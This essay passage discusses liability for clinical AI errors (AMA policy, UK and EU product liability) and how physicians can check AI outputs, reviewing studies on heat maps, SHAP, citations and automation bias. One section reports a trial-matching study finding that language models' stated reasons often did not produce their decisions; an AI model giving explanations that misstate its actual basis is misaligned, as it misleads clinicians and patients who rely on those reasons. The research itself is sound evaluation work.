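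These criteria are sensible, but different parties can meet different ones. In the sepsis case, the hospital had authority over the queue. The vendor knew most about how the score treated heart rate, and the physician on duty was probably best placed to prevent the harm that evening by going to look at the woman. All three would therefore share responsibility, but the criteria don't determine how much each should bear.

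On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, adopted a policy on the laws it will campaign for. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report its main demands:

- **Physicians** would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended. They would also have protection when they chose not to use a tool or declined to follow its recommendation.
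- **Vendors, manufacturers and distributors** would be liable when a defective product harms a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- **Hospitals, health systems, insurers and health technology vendors** would be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require the use of a specific product.

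Under this policy, a physician could be protected both when she follows a model and when she rejects it. That may be too generous. It could protect a physician who ignores an alarm because she is tired as well as one who ignores it because she has found a better explanation for the patient's fever, and only the second has a justification. The condition that she used the tool "as intended" could exclude some unjustified refusals. If the intended use of a sepsis score includes examining the patient, a physician who disregarded the patient's obvious confusion would not meet the condition.

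Limiting vendors' liability to "defective" software would also leave some harmed patients without compensation. Even the better of the two Epic sepsis models misses many septic patients, so a single missed case is no sign that the software is defective. If the physician was also careful, neither party has done anything wrong, and the patient may receive nothing. The same can happen after a false negative blood test.

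The AMA represents physicians, and its position on liability reflects their interests. In a document on the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported efforts to apportion AI liability appropriately and to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. A fair division might reduce what physicians owe, but nobody can assume so before working out what each party did. The AMA's policy on decision support tools is easier to defend on grounds unrelated to who pays. In that policy, the AMA promises to work with developers, regulators and specialty societies on standards for evaluation and validation, so that physicians receive information they can understand and evaluate.

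### The "liability sink" in Britain

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has a similar interest, made a parallel argument in a June 2026 paper. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes its description of the dilemma doctors face. They risk an allegation of negligence if they reject a correct output and the patient does badly. If they follow a bad recommendation, they risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over the system.

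Medical Protection wants the law reformed and identifies a gap in product liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim from its producer without proving that the producer was careless. But courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. So a patient harmed by a faulty triage program, unlike one harmed by a faulty infusion pump, probably has to prove negligence. Phillips notes that the law isn't entirely settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge, but essentially not standalone AI. The Law Commission plans to review the area.

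It is hard to see why a patient's rights should depend on whether the software came inside a machine. Treating software as a product would remove that anomaly and let patients claim against the producer, though they could still claim against the doctor as well.

Phillips defends negligence law because it lets a court look at everyone who contributed to the harm. She thinks a hospital's procurement team surely has some obligation to doctors and patients to assess, understand and monitor a tool. A court could blame both a hospital that deployed the tool irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. She concedes that the outcomes are unpredictable because no body of cases applies negligence to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers do not yet know what standard they must meet.

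### Contracts that send the decision back to the doctor

Vendors have often used their contracts to leave responsibility with doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023, over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A term like this is reasonable if the doctor has what she needs to make the final decision. A developer can't examine the patient, and it would be odd to hold it responsible when a physician disregards an abnormal heart tracing. But a developer can use the same term while withholding information the doctor needs. In the sepsis case, the vendor could have left every final decision to doctors while refusing to tell them how the score treated a slow pulse. Other courts need not reach the same result as the Alabama case.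 Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

Hospitals can resist such terms more easily than physicians can. Medical Economics (2025) warns that contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court, and that hospitals are exposed if they fail to vet and govern their tools. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises using the current buyer's market to bargain for monitoring information, indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that disclaiming everything was acceptable when software scheduled appointments but is not when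 it writes suicide risk assessments. A hospital that signs such a disclaimer without objecting has made a choice on its physicians' behalf and should be able to explain its reasons.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Britain. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes in a device or on its own. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies which embed AI in medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive.

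A patient must still show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This would be very hard to prove against a vendor that keeps its model secret, so the directive helps the patient in two ways.

The first kind of help is that a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If the vendor fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The second kind applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex. If the patient shows that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused her harm, the court must presume the point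 she has shown to be likely. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

If the directive applied to the sepsis case, the vendor would take a risk by refusing to explain. The woman might point to her beta-blocker, the low score and the model's reliance on heart rate, and ask for the results of tests on similar patients. She would not need to trace the calculation. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a licence that left final decisions to doctors could not by itself defeat her claim. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if the defect came from an update under its control.

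These rules help patients obtain compensation, but they don't help physicians at the bedside, because disclosure comes through a court after the harm has occurred. The prospect of disclosure might persuade vendors to test their systems on more groups of patients and publish the results, though it could also make some vendors more careful about what they write down.

### Who monitors, and who answers?

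Hospitals and manufacturers would each prefer the other to monitor a model once it is in use. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because many systems are too opaque for flaws to be easily identified. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

Neither hospitals nor developers seem able to do the job alone. The updated triage tool went from missing 6% of urgent patients on beta-blockers to missing 25%. A small hospital that sees four such patients a month would go from one missed case every four months to one every month, and staff could easily attribute the increase to chance for most of a year. Across 100 such hospitals, missed cases would rise from about 24 a month to 100, which the developer could notice within weeks, but only if the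 hospitals identified and reported them. The EU AI Act will divide the work in roughly this way once its postponed duties apply. According to Cognizant, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must monitor them, keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities immediately about a serious incident. Developers must monitor their products on the market.

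A more serious objection is that shared duties can leave nobody answerable. The physician can say she trusted the hospital, the hospital can say it trusted the vendor, and the vendor can point to the licence. The family then has three parties to question instead of one, each with lawyers and a reason to blame the others. Making the physician answer for everything is unfair to her, but it at least gives the family one person to question.

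Hospitals can meet part of this objection by deciding beforehand who will answer each question and by making one person responsible for getting the family all the answers. The law can meet another part through joint and several liability, which lets an injured patient recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that the physician may still pay more than her share. The arrangement also works only if the other parties can pay. Phillips warns that an AI provider may be abroad or insolvent when a patient tries to claim. That risk makes compulsory insurance for AI companies one of the AMA's more useful proposals, for patients as well as doctors.

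## Which elements of a case can still be checked

A physician has to answer for anything she could reasonably have checked herself, whatever responsibilities the hospital and the developer have. She can separately examine six elements of an AI-assisted decision: the data that went into the model, the clinical findings, the inference from findings to conclusion, the evidence behind the conclusion, the conclusion's agreement with guidelines, and its fit with the patient. The table shows what she can do about each one. The times are rough estimates.

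| Element | What to check it against | Risk score | Image classifier | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | The record, the laboratory system, the patient | Minutes, if the screen lists the inputs and their dates | Seconds: right patient, sharp picture, whole lesion in view | Seconds if she typed the case herself; much longer if the software searched the record |
| Clinical findings | Her own history and examination | Minutes at the bedside | Minutes: she looks at the picture and the patient | Minutes: she compares the findings in the answer with the patient |
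| Inference | Medical knowledge | Minutes if the vendor publishes a short formula; otherwise she can't | She can't, though a heat map may give a clue | She can check the written argument, but not whether it produced the answer |
| Evidence | Validation studies and clinical trials | Hours with the validation report, so a job for the hospital | The same | A few minutes for each source |
| Guidelines | The current guideline for the condition | Minutes, for the action the score prompts | Minutes, for the step that follows the label | Minutes, if she follows the guideline through herself |
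| Fit with this patient | The patient's history, other illnesses and wishes | Does a drug or a condition distort an input? | Does the patient resemble those in the training pictures? | Does the answer allow for the patient's other illnesses and wishes? |

### Checking what went in

The AMA worries about AI recommendations that look plausible but rest on bad inputs. In an example reported by Bettelheim, an AI system recommends a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify what information the system used.

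Suppose an AI assistant that reads the hospital record recommends the full dose of an antibiotic cleared by the kidneys. It relied on a kidney test from eight months ago because this morning's sample is still in the laboratory. The dose is right for someone with healthy kidneys, and the guideline it cites is real. A physician who checked only the reasoning would approve the dose, but she would probably catch the mistake if the screen showed the date of the test.

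A dated list of inputs is one of the most useful things a vendor can provide, and it requires no explanation of the model. Without one, the physician would have to search the record for newer results herself, which she hoped the assistant would do for her.

An input can also be up to date but mean something other than what she assumes. Pierce and colleagues want developers to state exactly what each term in their software means, which they call semantic transparency. One of their examples is the phrase "during 12 h" in the definition of acute kidney injury. A program might require low urine output in each of the 12 hours, or only a low total.

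For a patient who weighs 70 kg, the urine output limit is 35 ml an hour, or 420 ml over 12 hours. If he passes 30 ml in each of 11 hours and 60 ml in the other, his total is 390 ml. He meets the criterion for acute kidney injury if the program uses the 12-hour total, but not if it requires output below the limit in every hour. The physician could learn which rule the program uses from one line of documentation, but not from examining the patient.

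Clinical findings are easier to check because the physician can go to the patient. In the sepsis case, a few minutes at the bedside might have established whether the woman's confusion was new. But the physician has to notice when the software has treated missing data as a finding. For example, a summary might read "no confusion" when the triage nurse left that box empty and nobody had observed whether the patient was confused.

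### What a heat map leaves open

Developers use heat maps to show a radiologist which parts of an X-ray affected a classifier's output. To make one, software can cover a small square of the image with grey, run the classifier again and record how far its output falls. It repeats this across the whole image, then colours the squares red where the output fell most and blue where it hardly changed. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel without covering anything.

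Suppose a classifier gives an 80% probability of pneumonia. Covering a patch at the bottom of the right lung lowers this to 35%, and covering any other patch leaves it close to 80%. The bottom of the right lung will be red on the map.

The radiologist now knows where the output is sensitive, but not which feature of the red patch matters. The patch may contain a hazy shadow typical of pneumonia, part of a rib, the edge of the diaphragm and a wire from a heart monitor. Holm discusses this "interpretability gap", also using a heat map of the lungs as his example. The radiologist has to fill the gap herself, and people tend to confirm what they already think. If she has noticed the shadow, she will probably assume that the classifier responded to it too. She then becomes more confident, although the map gave her no new evidence about the shadow.

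A heat map gives a clinician better grounds for rejecting a classifier's output than for accepting it. If the red area is a corner of the film where a technician placed a marker, the clinician has good reason to disregard the output. A red area in a sensible place is much weaker evidence that the output is right, because a classifier can rely on the right region and still classify it incorrectly.

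Holm suggests that developers could narrow the gap by adding text that names the important features. This would help if the text accurately described what the classifier responded to. But a captioning program might write "hazy shadow" because radiologists usually describe such images that way, even if the classifier responded to something else.

Some critics make the same complaint about post-hoc explanations in general, because the reasons given may not be the ones that produced the output. Holm replies by comparing such explanations to the ideal gas law, a simplified formula relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it still helps people understand how gases behave, so a simplified account of a model might also be a genuine explanation.

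This is fair in principle, but chemists know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while a radiologist doesn't know when the heat map on her screen is unreliable. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it is too early to assume they never will.

### How SHAP divides up a score

A common post-hoc explanation of a risk score lists how much each input raised or lowered it. SHAP, a popular way to calculate this list, adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the patient's score and the average score as the gain.

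Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs, pulse and confusion. Its average prediction for the hospital's emergency patients is 6%. For the woman in the sepsis case, who is confused but has a normal pulse, it predicts 5%. SHAP needs to know what the model would predict from fewer inputs, so the software fills in each missing input with values from many other patients and averages the results:

- with neither input, 6%;
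- with her pulse alone, 3%;
- with her confusion alone, 16%;
- with both, 5%.

How much an input changes the prediction depends on which input the software adds first. SHAP therefore tries every order and takes the average.

| Order | Change from pulse | Change from confusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | −3 (from 6 to 3) | +2 (from 3 to 5) | −1 |
| Confusion first | −11 (from 16 to 5) | +10 (from 6 to 16) | −1 |
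| Average (SHAP value) | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The SHAP values and the average prediction always add up to the patient's score, which here is 6 − 7 + 6 = 5. Let v(S) be the prediction from a set of inputs S. The SHAP value of an input is the average of v(S with the input) − v(S) over all orders of the inputs, where S is the set of inputs that come before it. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders, so the software uses mathematical shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

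The −7 for a normal pulse might remind a physician of the beta-blocker, but she could easily misread the same list.

She might, for example, add the seven points back and conclude that the score would be 12% without the misleading pulse, but the model predicts 16% without it. SHAP values explain the patient's current score, but they don't predict what happens if one input changes, because one input's effect may depend on the others.

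The +6 for confusion is misleading for the same reason. Once the pulse is known, confusion adds only two points. The clinicians who investigated the case wanted to know why her confusion had counted for so little. In this small model, a normal pulse cancels most of the effect of confusion, and the list of SHAP values doesn't show this.

The values also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared the woman with patients in the resuscitation room, whose average prediction might be 20%, her contributions would have to add up to −15 instead of −1, even though she and the model were the same. Filling in missing inputs with other patients' values can also create combinations that no living person has, such as an upper blood pressure reading below the lower one. The model's predictions for such combinations mean little.

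Most importantly, SHAP can list only the model's inputs, so if the beta-blocker is not one of them, the physician has to think of it herself. SHAP also doesn't show whether an effect makes medical sense. A SHAP list with a negative value for asthma would have accurately described the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as lower-risk.

Physicians cannot test how well an explanation describes a model. According to Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care*, the AMA wants independent third parties, not developers, to assess whether clinical AI tools are explainable enough. An assessor could change one input at a time in a test copy of the software and check whether physicians who had read the explanation could predict the new score.

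### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Holm cites her claim that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Suppose a simple explanatory model gives the same answer as the opaque one for 95 patients in 100. For the other five, it explains an answer that the opaque model did not give, and the physician doesn't know which five. Even for the 95, the two models may have reached the same answer in different ways.

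This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. It is weaker against SHAP, whose values can be exactly right as averages and still mislead a reader who takes them for something else. Rudin's alternative deals with both problems, because a physician can read the model itself if developers build it as a short points score, a small decision tree or a brief list of rules.

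NEWS2, the British score for vital signs, is already transparent. A physician can see that new confusion adds three points, that a normal pulse adds none, and that the chart doesn't adjust for beta-blockers. But the chart doesn't show why confusion adds three points rather than two, or how well the total predicts sepsis. For that she needs validation, just as she would with an opaque model.

Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a physician.

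The two Epic sepsis models show how difficult it is to measure the accuracy lost by using a readable model. Physicians could have read the first model, with some effort, if Epic had published it. The second is more complex and performed better, but hospitals can also adjust it to their own patients, so some of its advantage may come from local data rather than complexity. To separate these effects, researchers would have to fit a readable model and an opaque one to the same patients with the same inputs.

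A hospital with such a comparison could at least measure how many more cases it would miss by choosing the readable model. Suppose that, with the same number of false alarms, the opaque model catches 60 of every 100 septic patients and the readable one catches 57. The readable model would be worth the three extra missed cases if physicians who could read it rescued more than three additional patients whom it had scored too low, such as patients on beta-blockers. That depends on how often physicians notice that a score is too low.

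### Does the source support the claim?

A language-model assistant presents its reasons in sentences, so a physician may feel that she can check everything. She has to distinguish whether the cited source supports the claim from whether the stated reasoning produced the answer.

A clinician can check cited evidence by reading it. Suppose the assistant recommends five days of an antibiotic instead of ten and cites a trial. She confirms that the paper exists and, more importantly, checks the result and who took part. The trial may have excluded people with weakened immune systems, and her patient may be having chemotherapy. The citation would then be genuine and the description of the trial accurate, but the trial would not support the recommendation for this patient.

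If each source takes three minutes to check, an answer with eight citations takes 24 minutes, which few physicians have. A physician can save time by opening only the sources the decision depends on. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for physicians to have enough information to judge a tool's output, which may include its data sources and grades for the medical evidence. Grades would help a physician choose which sources to open, but they rate the quality of a study, and a tool can cite an excellent study for a false claim.

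Claims about the patient also need checking against the record. A physician who knows the patient can often do this from memory, which makes it the easiest check on a language model's answer.

### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Reading can't settle the second question, whether the answer depends on the stated reason, but researchers can test this by removing the reason and seeing whether the answer changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by a team from Stanford, UCLA, Emory University and the Mayo Clinic, applies this test to clinical trial matching, which means deciding whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria.

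They began with cases in which a language-model system had rejected a patient, and extracted the reasons it gave. Another model then edited the patient's record just enough to remove those reasons, and a separate check excluded edits that were incoherent or introduced a new reason for rejection. The original system then judged the edited record. If poor kidney function was really the reason for a rejection, the system should accept the same patient with good kidney function.

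The systems often rejected the patient again. The best one changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. For one system, the rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7% when the researchers explicitly asked it to list what would have to change for the patient to qualify. The approach that reached 65.0% with GPT-4.1 reached 59.5% with GPT-5, so a newer model was not necessarily more faithful.

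These rates probably understate faithfulness somewhat, because a clinician who audited a sample of the edits found roughly 20% of them invalid. But even if the decision stayed the same after every invalid edit, the best system would have changed its decision in only about 81% of the valid cases, and the worst in about 33%.

A decision that stays the same doesn't prove that the stated reason played no part in it. The decision may also have depended on a factor missing from the explanation, or the system may have made a new mistake on the second reading. The patient records were synthetic, and the researchers tested only whether rejected patients became eligible, not the reverse. Still, a physician who told a patient that he could join the trial once his kidneys recovered would often have been wrong about the software's decision.

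In the team's own system, VERDICT, the language model only translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into separate conditions. The system marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated rule, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. The stated reasons must therefore be the ones that produced the decision, as long as the model translated the criteria and the record correctly.

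This did not reduce accuracy. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT running on GPT-4.1 judged 90.2% correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best system that left the decision to the language model. A panel of five GPT-5 judges supplied most of the correct answers for this set, and a clinician checked a sample, so the small difference is only weak evidence that VERDICT is more accurate. VERDICT also did best on a second set of 363 pairs with official human judgments, agreeing with 83.8% of them when running on GPT-5-mini.

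The result supports Rudin to some extent, since a decision step that people can read performed at least as well as one they can't. But trials have written entry criteria that a solver can apply. Nobody has written down a complete set of conditions for deciding whether a confused woman with a normal pulse has sepsis, so the method would be much harder to use for diagnosis.

VERDICT's mistakes also lead back to the input data. The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official judgments. In 31, the record lacked information and VERDICT filled the gap differently from the people who made the judgments. Only ten came from misreading the text. In one case, VERDICT judged a 65-year-old man with a clot in his lungs eligible. Its explanation was that he met the minimum age of 18 and that staff would have to confirm every other criterion in person.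 A physician can see from this explanation that VERDICT had little basis for calling him eligible.

A physician can also check whether an ordinary language model's written argument is good, even when she can't check whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. For example, one system rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, for a clinical trial on the grounds that the trial's description didn't mention children. Anyone who read the criteria would see that they didn't exclude children.

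### When a model states a rule and doesn't follow it

Agreement with guidelines has to be checked separately, because a language model can state a rule correctly and then break it. The trial-matching study tested several systems with and without explicit rules for handling missing information. The systems reached the required decision in 63% to 70% of cases without the rules, and in 65% to 68% with the rules in their instructions. Applying the rules separately to each criterion raised this to 71%–81%.

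These rules were for screening trial patients, but a physician using an assistant to apply a clinical guideline could meet the same problem. An answer may summarize the guideline accurately and then give a dose that the guideline doesn't recommend at the patient's age. The safest check is to open the guideline and work through it for the patient without relying on the assistant's summary.

A physician who has checked these elements needs to worry less about whether the model's explanation is faithful. If the findings are real, the sources support the claims and the guideline applies, she can use all of them in her own justification, even if none of them influenced the model. Faithfulness matters more when she gives the answer extra weight because the model has a good record, since she is then relying on an inference she hasn't seen. It also matters more when she tells a patient why the software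 reached its result, because the reason she gives may be false.

### Checking the conclusion instead of the inference

A physician can still check the findings, the cited evidence, the guidelines and whether the recommendation fits the patient. She can also check the inputs if the vendor shows them to her. She can't check the inference inside a large neural network, but she may not need to if she can confirm the conclusion in another way.

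Pierce and colleagues offer some support for this by arguing that accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about the current patient, and that causal explanations matter mainly for improving the care of future patients. On this argument, a good independent test of the conclusion should satisfy the physician even more than the model's average accuracy does, because the test concerns this particular patient.

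Such a test often exists for a positive diagnosis. If software flags a possible clot in a leg, an ultrasound can confirm it, and the physician can base her decision on the scan. If a classifier labels a mole as a melanoma, she can send a sample to a pathologist. In both cases the model only prompts a test, and a false alarm takes some of the patient's time and causes some worry and perhaps a small scar.

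Negative results are harder to confirm. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 moles and labels 50 as suspicious and 950 as harmless, but five of the 950 are melanomas. Biopsying the 50 is reasonable, but biopsying all 950 would defeat the purpose of the classifier. The physician can instead look at each mole herself and arrange to see the doubtful ones again, which is easier but less certain. A department that uses low scores to decide which patients can wait has the same problem, because if it gave every low-scoring patient a full assessment right away, the score would no longer serve that purpose.

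The other route also has to be independent of whatever misled the model. For the woman on the beta-blocker, a blood lactate test would have been a better check than a second score based on her pulse. Lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, but a normal result would not have ruled out sepsis.

Some conclusions can't be tested at the time the physician has to decide. If a model predicts that a patient's kidneys will fail within five years, the physician can't confirm this today. She also can't compare surgery with hormonal treatment by trying both on Mary, because Mary can have only one first treatment. In these cases the physician has to rely on studies of other patients and on her reasons for thinking that her patient resembles them.

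A check can show that a classifier was wrong without showing why. If the pathologist finds that a mole classified as melanoma is harmless, the physician can confidently reassure the patient. But she still doesn't know what caused the error, so she can't tell which future patients the classifier will misdiagnose for the same reason.

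## Whether clinicians notice when the model is wrong

These checks protect patients only if clinicians carry them out and notice when something is wrong. Hospitals that tell doctors to review every output assume that doctors will usually do both. To test this, researchers have given clinicians wrong outputs and measured how often the clinicians followed them.

### Biased models and their heat maps

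*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, which took place before language models were common in clinics. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

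The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

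The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps might have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

The biased models should have been a good test of heat maps, because their maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognised that a highlighted feature was irrelevant had an excellent reason to disregard the prediction. As with any heat map, though, clinicians had to interpret the highlighted area themselves.

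In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) found that physicians preferred outputs with an explanation, but that the method of explanation made no difference to what they said they would do. Physicians' preference for explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations would help them catch mistakes.

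### Faulty advice from a language model

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training helps. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

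Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the recommendations the second group received were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the faulty cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

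The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it is. Among 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell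 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Bad advice from people has a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. But a faulty model can mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

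Clinicians who repeat a model's mistake haven't necessarily copied it, because a difficult case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a good way to tell copied mistakes from independent ones. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them during the conversation in only some.

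When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. Seeing the suggestion may have caused this 17-point difference, but with only 13 physicians, the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant improved performance overall. Physicians listed up to three diagnoses, and the list included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. However, the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

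Many studies don't compare clinicians' mistakes with and without AI. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), for example, tested an assistant based on OpenAI's o3 model. It reports rates of 23.9% for over-reliance, meaning trust in an incorrect output, and 4.6% for distrust of a correct one. These rates alone don't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes without the assistant.

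### Reasons that help and reasons that mislead

Language models can give reasons in prose, which should be easier to assess than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the unaided group.

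Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The last column below gives the share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| What radiologists saw | Model's top diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
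| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who read the model's reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses much better than those who saw a list, but no better than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who read it also received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many cases, and reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment across all of them. The experiment supports asking a model for its reasoning, but it is weak evidence that physicians use the reasoning to catch mistakes.

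The result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists don't look for a sixth. If they are right, the FDA's earlier preference for software that offers several options may have done less to support independent judgment than the agency hoped.

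Citations are another kind of reason, and physicians can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, an assistant that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered first without help, then read CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

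Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they handled a disagreement with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| When the physician and CORA disagreed | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
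| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept her right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always rejected the model's wrong answer when they found no support for it. But when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Questions with misleading sources may have been harder, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been more willing to see support in the source.

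Even so, the result weakens the advice to open the cited source. These physicians did look at the sources, but CORA had selected them. A passage can be genuine and relevant even though a newer guideline or the next paragraph contradicts it. When a lot depends on the answer, the physician should also look for a source herself.

Other studies also give little reason to expect much from explanations alone. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's advice with either figures on its performance, a list of influential features or a comparable example. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of infections, compared with 10% using a conventional rule. Telling people how accurate the model was helped them as much as explaining its individual outputs, as one would expect on the Validation View. In *Performance of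 Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

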